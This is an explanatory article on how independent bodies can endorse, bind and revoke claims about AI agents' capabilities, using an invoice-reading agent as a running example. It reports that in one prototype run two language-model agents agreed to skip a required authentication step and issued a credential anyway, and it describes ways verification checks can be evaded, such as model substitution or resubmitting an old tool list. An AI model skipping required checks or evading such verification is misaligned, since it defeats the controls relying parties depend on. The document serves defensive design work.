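# Third-party endorsement of AI agent capabilities and its revocation

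## What it means to vouch for an agent's capabilities

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, memory and tools it uses to carry out tasks, such as browsing the web, sending email or editing a company's records. In third-party endorsement of an agent's capabilities, an independent body tests whether the agent performs a named operation to a stated standard and, if it does, signs a statement saying so. Other people and programs can use the statement to decide whether to give the agent that kind of work. The statement normally has an expiry date, and the body can withdraw it earlier if it is no longer true.

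Independent testing of agents is still uncommon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Its safety section reports third-party testing for three (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and no information on it for 23. Only nine of the 30 had published scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Certification schemes have begun to appear since. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported one in October from the American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it covers business risk in general rather than any one capability.

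Suppose a company runs an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts into an accounting system. A testing laboratory tries the agent on a set of invoices and endorses the claim that it misreads at most 5% of them, provided the agent keeps the same model and list of tools. The laboratory is the endorser and the company is the agent operator. A customer whose bills go through the agent is the relying party, which reads the endorsement and decides whether to act on it. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how the customer handles the invoices. A customer with 2,000 invoices a month could face up to about 100 misread ones, which may be fine if a clerk checks the large sums but unacceptable if payments go out automatically.

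### Why naming the model is not enough

The laboratory ties its statement to a tool list as well as a model because an agent's capabilities depend on more than its model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which is the agent as set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, memory and available tools. Two instances can share a model and still behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

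An agent's performance can depend heavily on its scaffold, or harness, which is the program around the model that determines what text reaches it, which tools it can call and what happens when a step fails. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data behind published papers and asked them to reproduce particular results, in 39 tasks. At the same reasoning effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (since superseded) solved 37 tasks (94.9%) in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own agent program, and 20 (51.3%) in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.4 read the answer off a rendered figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. It often did this after abandoning the original code, and in those cases the readings were right only about half the time.

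CORE-Agent is not worse with every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, but 92.3% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The reasoning settings differed, so this comparison is less well controlled.

A gap of 44 points is probably at the high end. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a smaller one on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. The paper concludes that a benchmark score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. How much the scaffold matters depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models in a similar order, and found a reliability of 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of Nadgir and colleagues' task set, but only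 0.151 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web. The low figure is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577). Still, a laboratory that has tested the invoice agent in one scaffold should not expect its 5% figure to hold in another.

### Identity, capability and permission

Who an agent is, what it can do and what it is allowed to do are separate questions, and establishing one gives no evidence about the others.

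Identity is the most developed of them in practice, though only slightly. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to every web request it sends, and a website can check the signature to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 they studied that did this. The signature doesn't show whether the agent will do a task correctly, such as filling in a form.

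*AgentDID* (2026) is a design for agent identities that carry signed credentials. Its sample capability credential includes a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a test suite called AgentBench, with component scores such as 0.75 for using tools in a simulated web shop. The score describes performance rather loosely, since a customer cannot use it to estimate how many invoices the agent will misread.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes a teaching case about permission. A firm's document agent emails a file to a press address. The agent is able to send email, and its chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account. But the firm's policy requires a grant from its authorization server, the program that issues permissions, naming the recipient and the file, and the server holds no such grant. The agent therefore had the capability to send the file but not the permission.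 The invoice agent could be in the same position, since a 2% error rate would not give it permission to pay any bill. The enforcement point, the program that allows or refuses the agent's actions, has to check permission separately.

Vocabulary makes the confusion worse. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses "capability" to mean the tools an agent has, but an agent can have an excellent document reader and still misread invoices. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* proposed best practices for identity and permission. A newer draft has since replaced it. From here on, a "capability claim" means a statement that an agent can perform a named operation under stated conditions and to a stated standard.

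### Signatures, hashes and certificates

A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The laboratory keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text of its statement. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the text, even by changing 5% to 3%. According to the glossary entry *digital signature* from NIST, the American standards institute, a signature assures a relying party of who signed and that the content is intact, and it prevents the signer from later denying having signed.

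A valid signature does not show that a claim is true. A laboratory can sign "at most 5%" without ever running the test, and the signature will still verify. The same limit applies to the records behind a claim, because cryptography can protect a record from later changes but can't show that it was accurate or complete when written. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself, with a cryptographic chain linking the entries. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

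A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry gives the properties that matter: the output has a fixed length, nobody can feasibly construct an input to match a given fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. So the laboratory can put a hash of the agent's tool list into its statement, and a relying party can later compute the hash of the current list and compare. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* makes this a condition of access:

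$$H(t) = H^{cert}$$

where $H^{cert}$ is the hash recorded in the certificate and $H(t)$ is the hash of the tools the agent has at time $t$. If the two differ, the agent loses access. The comparison is only as good as what goes into it. For closed-source tools the design hashes the public description (name, version and interface), so a supplier who changes the code and leaves the description alone would not trip the check.

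A certificate in the usual technical sense shows whose public key it is. According to NIST's *certificate* entry, a trusted party signs a statement that binds a public key to its owner, often with a period of validity. People also use the word for any signed statement meant to stay valid for months or years, and the laboratory's endorsement would be a certificate in that broader sense.

### From claim to expiry

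An endorsement starts as a claim, and many claims are too vague to test. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it states which policy applies, which actions and period it covers, which records will decide the matter, and who keeps them. The decision rule must also be fixed before anyone looks at the results. "Our agent reads invoices accurately" meets none of these requirements. The operator would have to identify the model version and tools, specify which kinds of invoice are in scope, say whether one wrong digit or a missing due date counts as a misreading, and agree that the laboratory's own scoring decides. Zhao derives these requirements mostly from claims about what agents did in the past, but adds that an evaluation claim must name the version tested and cannot establish whether the result transfers to a new deployment.

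The invoice laboratory then tests the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testing might work for a related certificate, which states how independently an agent operates. The developer gives an outside body a privately deployed working copy of the agent and a written case for the level it seeks, and the body runs its own private evaluations against that case. The laboratory could do much the same, and keeping its test invoices private would make it harder for the operator to tune the agent to them.

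If the agent passes, the laboratory signs a statement, which then has to reach the relying party. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes two routes for a similar kind of statement. In the "passport" model, the subject carries the signed result and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party sends the subject's evidence to the checking service and gets the result back directly. The passport model spares the laboratory a query for every customer, but it leaves copies of the endorsement in circulation that don't change if the laboratory later revises or withdraws its endorsement.

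The customer must therefore check that the signature is valid and that the key belongs to a laboratory the customer trusts. The customer must also check that the endorsement refers to the agent actually handling the invoices, that it is in date, and that the laboratory has not withdrawn it. The customer's judgment about 5% matters only if all these checks pass.

The endorsement ends when it expires or when the laboratory revokes it, which means permanently withdrawing it before the expiry date, for instance by marking it on a published list. In the autonomy-certificate design, a change to the agent's technical specifications or operating environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the issuing procedure. This works only if the operator knows about the change. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms in the *Index*,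 selects the model automatically. A company that built its invoice agent on such a platform might not learn that the agent no longer used the model the laboratory had tested.

### The certification proposal of Chan and colleagues

Much of this outline appears in Chan and colleagues, who treat certification as part of a wider infrastructure for agents that also includes identifiers for individual instances and methods for tying an agent to a legally responsible person. They define certification infrastructure as tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates about agents. A user, a deployer or an outside auditor could make the claims in a certificate. Verifying it means checking that the claims are true and that the certificate belongs to the agent instance on the other end of the connection. They list the second check as an open research question.

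Their example claims are a mixed group:

- which tools the agent can access;
- how capable it is, taking into account modifications made after training;
- the level of autonomy at which it has authority to act;
- how it handles sensitive information, for example whether it deletes such information from memory after use.

Only the capability item is strictly a capability claim. Chan and colleagues include it because a weaker agent may be more vulnerable to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that it reads) from a stronger one. A user might therefore want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself, in which case a high capability score would count against the other agent. Chan and colleagues also warn that checking an agent's capability after modifications would likely require analyzing logs of its behaviour, and that nobody has yet solved how to do this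 without exposing private data.

A relying party sometimes does not need a certificate if it can inspect the agent's work. Chan and colleagues point out that a customer who knows nothing about a coding agent's general reliability can still run software to test the code it delivers. Inspection is less practical when the agent reads invoices, because checking whether it read one correctly mostly means reading the invoice again, which is the labour the customer hoped to save. Auditing the companies that build or host agents is another substitute for certificates, but a weak one if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

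They acknowledge that some properties may be impossible to verify, in which case a certificate gives a false sense of security, and that certifiers can be incompetent or captured, as happened with privacy seals for websites. At a minimum, they say, a certificate should contain only claims about what someone can feasibly know, given the state of the science. Under that condition, a certificate could include an agent's measured error rate on a described set of invoices, but not a promise that the agent will never pay a fraudulent bill.

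They leave open when an endorser should revoke, hinting only that claims about future behaviour could become outdated the longer an agent operates. This follows fairly directly from their definition of an instance, which includes its memory and interaction history, so the invoice agent running in June is not quite the one the laboratory tested in March, even if nobody has changed its settings. By contrast, the tool-list design in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* deliberately ignores changes in memory. That keeps the check simple and avoids constant false alarms, but it would miss an agent that had stored a wrong rule about date formats and applied it for months. Any rule based on configuration changes is also little help when customers report an 8% error rate and the configuration has not changed.

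### A narrower "endorsement" in remote attestation

Engineers already use the word "endorsement" in a different sense in remote attestation, a set of methods by which one computer shows another that it is in its intended state. A bank's system, for example, can use these methods to refuse to deal with a machine that might be compromised. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes the architecture and is the common reference for it, though it is formally an informational document and not an internet standard.

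In that scheme, a machine measures its own software and sends the signed measurements, called evidence, to an appraising service. The service compares them with known good values and produces a result for the relying party. It also needs a reason to trust the parts of the machine that measure and sign, which an endorsement provides. An endorsement is a secure statement in which an endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the integrity of the machine's capabilities, "such as Claims collection and Evidence signing". If hardware does the signing, the endorsement might be the manufacturer's certificate for that hardware's public key. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements*, a draft update by Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), keeps endorsements as an input to the appraisal.

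In an RFC 9334 endorsement, the endorser vouches that a machine's measuring hardware is sound, whereas the laboratory vouches that the invoice agent makes few mistakes. A machine with flawless measuring hardware can still run an agent that makes many mistakes.

The laboratory could publish hashes of the model and tool list it tested, and remote attestation could then show a customer that the running agent matches them. The model would be harder to verify than the tool list, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models from another company. Where such a model runs on its provider's servers, measurements of the operator's own machine would not show which version answered, so the provider would have to supply evidence too.

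## What an endorsement contains and how it is tied to one agent

There is no agreed standard for endorsing an agent's capabilities, but several people have proposed formats. The proposals show what their designers intend an endorsement to contain, not whether the formats work. Some include a prototype and timings, while others include no tests. None describes a laboratory using the format to endorse agents in commercial service.

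### The 2025 capability attestation draft

The most direct attempt is *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document submitted to the IETF. An Entity Attestation Token is a signed set of statements about a device, such as a smartphone, that helps a relying party decide how far to trust the device. Huang adds eight fields so that the token can describe an agent.

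One field gives the agent a unique identifier, and another lists its capabilities. The draft's example list includes planning methods, language models, two tools (web access and running code), styles of reasoning, and whether the agent can delegate work. Most of these are components of the agent, and none is a capability claim in the sense used here, because none is about how well the agent does anything.

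The policy field sets limits on the agent. The example restricts access to personal data, requires explainability, and sets a maximum of 0.8 for "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. The field therefore combines permissions with settings. Temperature can affect how well the agent performs, so a laboratory would want to record it. The data restriction is a permission, and it has no effect until an enforcement point applies it.

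The version field records the version of the capability declaration, which can stay the same when the agent changes. The model fingerprint is more useful, but Huang allows it to be either a hash or an identifier. A hash of the model's weights changes if someone retrains the model, but an identifier such as a product name might not. An operator that reaches its model over the internet has no weights to hash, so it would have to use the name.

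The `dynamic_proof` field holds a response to a challenge or some other outside validation. Huang defines it in one line and does not specify what the challenge should test.

The field for nested modules lets each component of an agent, such as its planner, carry its own signed token. This suits agents built from several suppliers' parts, but endorsing each part doesn't endorse the whole agent. Suppose one module misreads 2% of invoices and another enters 2% of them wrongly. If the errors are independent, about 4% of invoices will be processed wrongly, and the figure could be higher if one module handles the other's output badly.

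The endorsements field names the issuer and the certificate type and carries a signature "over the claims or schema". A schema only sets out which fields a document has, so an endorser that signs it vouches for the declaration's layout, not for anything the agent can do. The certificate type in Huang's example is "capability-schema". Relying parties must check the endorser's signature and whether the certificate has been revoked, but none of the eight fields has a defined place for a test result or the test conditions.

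Huang's draft has little standing. It has one author and one version, dated 13 June 2025, and the IETF's tracker lists it as expired and archived, with no successor. It gives two expiry dates, 3 and 15 December 2025. It also cites the wrong standard for the token format, RFC 9248, which is Rosen's *Interoperability Profile for Relay User Equipment* and concerns video equipment for deaf and hard-of-hearing callers. The correct standard is RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025). The error is easy to correct, but a careful review would probably have caught it.

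*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, a separate draft by Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), cites the token format correctly. It also keeps capability and permission further apart, with one field for the agent's high-level functions and another for the services it may call. But the functions are still only labels, such as "slice-optimization" for a task in mobile networks. The February version had an expiry date of 27 August 2026.

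### Test scores and multiple signatures

The sample credential in *AgentDID* comes closer to an endorsement of performance, because it contains a score, along with the benchmark's version, a link to the full report, and a hash of the dataset. With the hash, a laboratory could keep its test invoices private and still show an auditor later which set it had used. The sample hash begins with e3b0c44, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, so it is presumably a placeholder.

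The design also sets out checks for the issuer to make before signing. The issuer confirms who controls the agent, then checks the model by requesting some text and looking for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some providers build into their models' output. This check works only if the model's provider adds a watermark. The issuer then sends test queries to each tool the agent declares and runs benchmarks suited to the agent's field.

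The prototype seems to do much less. *AgentDID* describes an issuing program that takes a stored template, inserts the applicant's identifier and signs the result. The experiments measure cost and speed, not whether agents with higher scores do better work. The security proof assumes the issuer is honest, so it does not cover a false score with a valid signature.

In *AgentDID*, an issuer signs a whole credential. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a longer document in which different authorities sign different parts. It has ten categories of information, including the underlying model, capabilities, permissions, legal compliance and performance. The NANDA index, a proposed directory of agents, builds on the same approach. In Grogan's example, a bank hires an agent to prepare regulatory reports. The agent's provider signs the document, as do a compliance consultancy that checked the agent's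 knowledge of the rules and a security firm that assessed its controls.

Each signature records who signed, when, which sections they checked and how confident they were. The bank can decide which authorities it accepts for which sections. Dividing the work this way is sensible because a security firm may know nothing about financial reporting. It also means a mistake by one authority need not discredit the rest.

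A reader may give a signature more credit than it deserves. A document with three signatures looks well supported even if none of the signers checked the error rate. The confidence levels are also hard to compare, because Grogan makes them specific to each authority and gives no common scale. The performance category mixes measured error rates with user ratings. Grogan reports no tests of the design, so it is unknown whether customers would read the scopes carefully.

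For the invoice agent, the useful parts are *AgentDID*'s record of a particular test and Grogan's statement of what each signer checked.

### An endorsement for the invoice agent

The following invented endorsement combines them:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Endorser | Example Testing Laboratory |
| Agent | Invoice agent of Example Accounts Ltd, with its public key |
| Claim | Misreads at most 5% of invoices in scope |
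| Scope | Printed invoices in English, up to three pages, in US dollars |
| Misreading | Wrong or missing supplier, invoice number, due date or total |
| Result | 31 misread out of 1,000 private test invoices, 2–6 March 2026 |
| Test set | Hash of the 1,000 invoices and their correct answers |
| Configuration | Model version, scaffold version, temperature, hash of the tool list; memory empty at the start |
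| Validity | 16 March to 15 September 2026, unless withdrawn earlier |
| Status | Address of the laboratory's status list |
| Permissions | None granted |
| Signature | The laboratory's signature over every entry above |

The result row gives the count as well as the claimed limit, so a customer can see how much margin the laboratory allowed for chance. The scope matters just as much, because a customer whose suppliers send handwritten invoices learns little from this endorsement, even if it is true. The signature has to cover every row, or someone could delete "in English" without invalidating the signature.

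### Keys and fresh challenges

The table describes the agent that the laboratory tested. A customer also needs to know that the agent now reading its invoices is the same one. The customer can start checking this with the public key, because the agent holds the matching private key and can prove it by signing something.

*AgentDID* gives each agent two pairs of keys, an operational pair for everyday signing and an administrative pair for authorizing changes to the agent's published record. A thief with only the operational key could impersonate the agent but not change that record.

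An old signature could be a recording, so the relying party sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the agent signs it together with its credentials. In *AgentDID*, the relying party then checks that:

- the signature matches the agent's published key and covers the new nonce;
- a trusted issuer signed each credential;
- each credential names this agent and is in date.

The list has no check for revocation, so a withdrawn credential would pass until it expired. In the prototype, these steps took about 6.5 seconds, most of which was spent waiting for the blockchain that stored the public keys.

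Passing a challenge to prove control of the agent's private key shows that whoever answered can use the key at that moment. It doesn't show what software is using the key. The operator could have an expensive model tested, obtain the endorsement, and then give the key to a cheaper model, and every signature would still verify.

*AgentDID* tries to narrow this gap by setting the agent a small task. In its example, the agent must summarize a passage, look up the date with one tool and compute a hash of the passage with another before a deadline. A correct answer shows that the agent is online and that it, or something it forwarded the task to, such as a more capable agent, can use those tools. The security proof does not exclude such forwarding, because it defines readiness by externally observable behaviour.

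A customer could make the task more relevant by sending an invoice whose contents the customer already knows. One invoice would show very little about the agent's accuracy, because an agent that misreads 20% of invoices would still pass four times out of five.

The two sides also check for lost memory by hashing their copies of the conversation and comparing the results, which takes milliseconds even for a transcript of 10 million tokens (the units in which models process text). If the hashes match, both sides have the same transcript, though the model may still not be using it properly.

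### Hashing the tool list

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* binds the certificate to the agent's tools as well as its key. For each tool, the design records an identifier, a version, the permissions, and a hash of the source code where available. It puts the entries in a standard form so the same tools always produce the same hash. The certificate also names the model and its version.

When an agent requests access to something, a program at the enforcement point makes four checks:

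1. The certificate traces back to a trusted authority through valid signatures, and no certificate in the chain grants more than the one above it.
2. The hash of the agent's current tools equals the hash in the certificate.
3. The agent's trust tier allows the access it wants.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

Only the second check concerns the tools. The third is about permission, so even the exact agent that the endorser tested can fail it.

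The checks take little time. Hashing a list of 100 tools took about 52 microseconds on an ordinary laptop processor. The whole system, including a signed log of interactions, added roughly 10 milliseconds to a five-agent task that lasted about 60 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls.

The system also detected all seven attacks that its designers staged against the live five-agent setup, but only two of these tested the tool list. In one, an agent acquired a tool missing from its certificate, and in the other, someone replaced a tool's code. Three more attacks failed checks on other parts of the certificate, such as the model's name. The remaining two were a tampered log and an agent that returned an attacker's text instead of its model's output. The result is encouraging for a prototype, but it is weak evidence of how the system would perform against attackers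 who have studied it and can choose their own methods.

Detecting a new tool depends on who reports the agent's current tools. In a privacy-protecting version of the design, the agent computes the hash itself, so a compromised agent could presumably submit the old list. A tool gateway that sees every call is better placed to notice a new tool, provided the agent cannot bypass it. The privacy-protecting version lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing all of it, for example to hide its suppliers from a competitor, but it raises verification time from about 0.1 to 13.8 milliseconds.

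A correct list can also be uninformative if it includes a tool for running code, because the agent can then write new programs without changing the hash. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* acknowledges this and suggests confining such tools to a restricted environment or monitoring them as they run. The invoice agent probably doesn't need to run code, and leaving that tool out would make its endorsement easier to interpret.

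### Checking the model by replay

The text-substitution attack passed every certificate check. The system caught it afterwards by replay, running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs.

If a substitute model passes $n$ such checks on randomly chosen inputs, there is a limit to how often it can differ from the declared model. At 99% confidence, the share of inputs on which its output would fail the comparison is at most

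$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

This gives about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. The result holds only if the test inputs resemble the agent's real work and an attacker cannot tell which ones will be checked.

Replay also needs a model that gives nearly the same output each time, and many models don't. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* ran nine models repeatedly at temperature zero and measured how closely the characters of their outputs matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against itself and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169, while outputs from different models averaged 0.114. At the best single threshold, the paper reports a Youden's J of 0.572, which means the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43 percentage points. For many models, one comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has been substituted.

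Replay worked better on models that the researchers had retrained to contain backdoors, detecting the altered model at least 90% of the time across 357 test configurations.

A successful replay shows that the agent processed its input with the declared model. If another agent had garbled the invoice before this agent received it, the replay would reproduce the same wrong answer.

### Naming the recipient

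An endorser can also restrict who may rely on a statement. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, proposes signed attestations with an optional field, `aud`, for the intended audience. An attestation that names one company's service is context-bound, meaning it is invalid everywhere else. Anyone may accept an attestation without the field. Rodriguez recommends naming the recipient for financial approvals and sensitive data, and omitting it for routine public services.

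The scheme builds the capability into the agent's name as a path. An agent named under "workflow/approval" can hold an attestation for a narrower task, such as approving invoices, but not for workflows in general. If its capability path changes, it becomes a new agent and needs a new attestation.

A relying party checks an endorsement in nine steps. It reads the name, obtains the issuer's key, and verifies the signature, expiry date, issuer and agent name. It then confirms that the attested capabilities fit the agent's name, that they cover the requested operation, and that any named recipient matches.

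None of the nine, as specified, requires the agent to sign a fresh challenge, so someone who copied an attestation could apparently present it to the named recipient until it expired. The recipient field only limits where a stolen copy works, so a careful design would also require a challenge to limit who can use it.

The issuer is also a problem for third-party endorsement. In this scheme, the issuer is the organization that vouches for the agent, and Rodriguez says it normally runs the agent's infrastructure too. If the invoice company signs a claim about its own agent's capabilities, an independent laboratory would still have to check it. Rodriguez says an attestation proves what an issuer signed, but "does not prove that an endpoint is online or behaviorally competent".

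### Hardware attestation

Remote attestation can provide evidence about the software using a key. In the hardware version, a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment takes and signs measurements of that software. In *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), the relying party checks the signature, nonce and timestamp as well as the measurements, so that old evidence doesn't pass as new.

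Matching the configuration the laboratory tested would be much stronger evidence than holding the key, because the operator could not switch to a cheaper model inside the measured environment without changing the measurements.

When the model runs on its provider's servers, the evidence has to come from the provider, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that most model services don't offer the necessary hardware attestation. For models whose weights are private, Messous and colleagues suggest that the agent supply a model identifier, which the relying party can match against an endorsement from the provider. The relying party must then trust the provider, and still can't verify which model answered a particular request. A cryptographic proof of the model's entire computation could verify this without special hardware, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* puts the time at about 120 seconds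 per proof even for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Even complete hardware evidence has limits. Customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. An agent running attested code can still acquire tools if the measurements do not cover its tool list. It can also follow hostile instructions hidden in an invoice, since the attested code is supposed to read invoices.

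These methods establish only that the agent matches the endorsement, not that the endorsement is true. An invoice agent could pass every check and still misread 20% of a customer's invoices if the laboratory had tested it on unusually easy ones or scored its results carelessly.

Customers therefore need some reason to trust the laboratory. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, call this organizational trust. They say it is unresolved how to identify trustworthy issuers and what legal framework would let others rely on them. They mention the European Union's eIDAS regulation as one possible model. It provides for official lists of trusted issuers, but it covers people and legal entities and would need adapting for agents.

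### When language models run the checks

The same paper describes a prototype in which the agents' own language models ran the security procedures. Each agent had credentials signed by other agents and a decentralized identifier, which the agent controlled itself and whose public keys were on a shared ledger. Ordinary software tools made and checked the signatures. The language models decided what to send, which tool to call and when to move to the next step, following instructions written in plain English. The designers chose language models partly because they can interpret credentials that contain free text.

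Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested two groups of two agents, built with different software frameworks. In each group, the agents had to authenticate each other, and then one had to issue a credential to the other. The researchers ran this procedure 100 times per model in each group. They ran a second procedure 10 times per model, in which agents from different groups had to authenticate each other. They refer to five OpenAI models but name four, so there were at least 840 runs.

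Completion rates varied widely. With GPT-4.1, nearly every run succeeded within one group and between the two groups, but few succeeded within the other group, although the instructions were largely the same. Some agents asked again for data they had already received, while others authenticated and then waited indefinitely. In several cases, a model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute when passing along a credential, which then failed verification.

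Those failures mostly wasted time, since an altered credential that gets rejected does no harm. In one more serious run, an agent failed to authenticate, but the two agents agreed that checking in one direction was enough and issued a credential, contrary to their instructions.

One security failure in at least 840 runs is a low rate, but the paper describes no attacker trying to cause one. Someone who wanted a credential could write messages to persuade the other agent to skip a step. The models are old, and current ones would probably complete more of the runs, but they could still be persuaded, unlike ordinary code that checks a signature.

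Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on their implementation. They plan to move credential handling into ordinary code, leaving the language model to start conversations, decide which credentials to share, and interpret the claims in them. For the invoice agent, code could also do most of the interpreting, because a program can compare "at most 5%" with the customer's own limit.

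## How endorsements expire or are withdrawn

Suppose that in June the laboratory finds the invoice agent misreading 20% of invoices. The endorsement runs until 15 September, and copies already in circulation will pass signature and date checks until then. Either the copies must expire quickly, or customers need a way to find out that the laboratory has withdrawn the endorsement.

Most designs for expiring or revoking signed statements about an AI agent cover its identity or permissions, not its capabilities. The same mechanisms apply to capability endorsements, because expiry and revocation work the same way whatever the statement is about.

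### Certificates, tokens and context-bound attestations

| | Certificate | Short-lived token | Context-bound attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Months or years | Seconds, minutes or hours | The length of a task, session or configuration, usually with a time limit as well |
| What ends it | Its expiry date, or revocation | Expiry, unless the endorser renews it | The end of the task or session, a change of configuration, or the time limit |
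| What the relying party must fetch | A status list, or an answer from the endorser | Usually nothing, once it has the endorser's public key | Usually nothing from the endorser, but it must know whether the task or session is still open |
| If the endorser is offline | The certificate still verifies, but its status goes out of date | The agent has no valid endorsement once the current token expires | Open tasks can finish, but new ones can't start |
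| What the endorser learns about use | Little if relying parties download a list, every check if they send queries | How often the agent renews, and so when it is active | The recipient or task, because the attestation names it |

Real designs mix these forms. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a fairly pure certificate that adds the agent's capabilities, its owner, and addresses for revocation to X.509, the certificate format websites use. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes tokens that last an hour by default and 24 hours at most. Each token also carries a hash of the human instruction that started the task, which makes it partly context-bound. Both papers are Internet-Drafts, and the ACAP draft expired in September 2026.

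A five-minute token shows only that the laboratory had not withdrawn the endorsement when it issued the token. The laboratory may have tested the agent much earlier, so the token adds no evidence about how well the agent reads invoices. To make withdrawal faster, the laboratory could sign a six-month certificate for the test result and run a server that issues five-minute tokens confirming that the result still stands.

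### Revocation lists and online queries

The simplest way to withdraw a certificate is to publish a list:

1. The laboratory adds the endorsement's serial number to its list of withdrawn endorsements.
2. It signs the list, including the time of issue and the time when the next list is due.
3. A customer downloads the list, checks the signature and dates, and looks for the serial number.
4. The customer reuses the downloaded copy until the next list is due.

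Anyone can host copies of the list of withdrawn endorsements, because checking the signature would reveal any change. The list also needs dates, because without them someone whose endorsement was withdrawn could pass off as current last month's list, which is genuine but doesn't include the withdrawal.

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) specifies a revocation list for agents. It is one person's Internet-Draft, has no formal standing at the IETF, and is due to expire on 12 December 2026. In the June version on the IETF's tracker, a registry must update its list within 15 minutes of accepting a revocation. Each list also states when the next is due, at most 15 minutes after issue, and relying parties must not use the old list for new checks after that time. If the registry publishes every 15 minutes and always includes the latest revocations, relying parties can learn of a withdrawal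 within about 15 minutes. The rules as written allow a delay of nearly 30 minutes, because a registry could issue a list without the new revocation just before its 15-minute deadline, and relying parties could use that list for another 15 minutes.

A relying party can avoid waiting for the next list by making an online status query, in which it sends the endorsement's identifier to the endorser and receives the current status. Singla requires a live query for every request that involves a sensitive permission, and forbids relying parties from reusing old answers. The April version lists payments, messages, running programs and creating further agents as sensitive. Even a live answer can be slightly out of date, because the draft allows a registry's replicas 45 seconds to synchronize.

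Live queries put a heavy load on the endorser when there are many agents. If an agent makes 20 calls a minute and each call needs a query, that comes to 28,800 queries a day. For 10,000 such agents, the endorser would have to answer about 3,333 queries a second continuously.

Queries also show the endorser who is using which agent, and when. *SoK* (Krul and Ruj, 2024) surveys systems in which people carry their own digital credentials and a service can check a credential without contacting its issuer. This is partly to prevent a central authority from accumulating information about how people use their identities. With agents, that information would often be commercial. From one customer's queries, the laboratory could estimate how many invoices the customer processes and notice when business slows down.

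### One bit per endorsement

A status list can be very small if each endorsement takes only one bit. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, defines a format for this in *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024). The final version (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) became a W3C Recommendation, or finished standard, in May 2025.

Suppose the laboratory assigns the invoice agent position 94,567 in its revocation list. The endorsement must contain that number and the list's address, both covered by the laboratory's signature. A customer downloads the list, checks its signature, decompresses it and reads the bit at position 94,567. The bit is 1 if the laboratory has revoked the endorsement and 0 otherwise. The laboratory records suspensions in a separate list, where it can change a bit back to 0.

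The default list has 131,072 positions and takes up 16 KB. If the laboratory has revoked only a handful of endorsements, nearly all the bits are zeros, and GZIP compresses the list to a few hundred bytes, according to W3C. The list compresses less as revocations accumulate. If 1% of the positions are revoked at random, no compression method can get it below about 1.3 KB on average.

The size of the list also protects privacy. When a customer downloads it, the laboratory can see that someone is checking one of up to 131,072 endorsements, but not which one. This is why the standard makes 131,072 the minimum length as well as the default.

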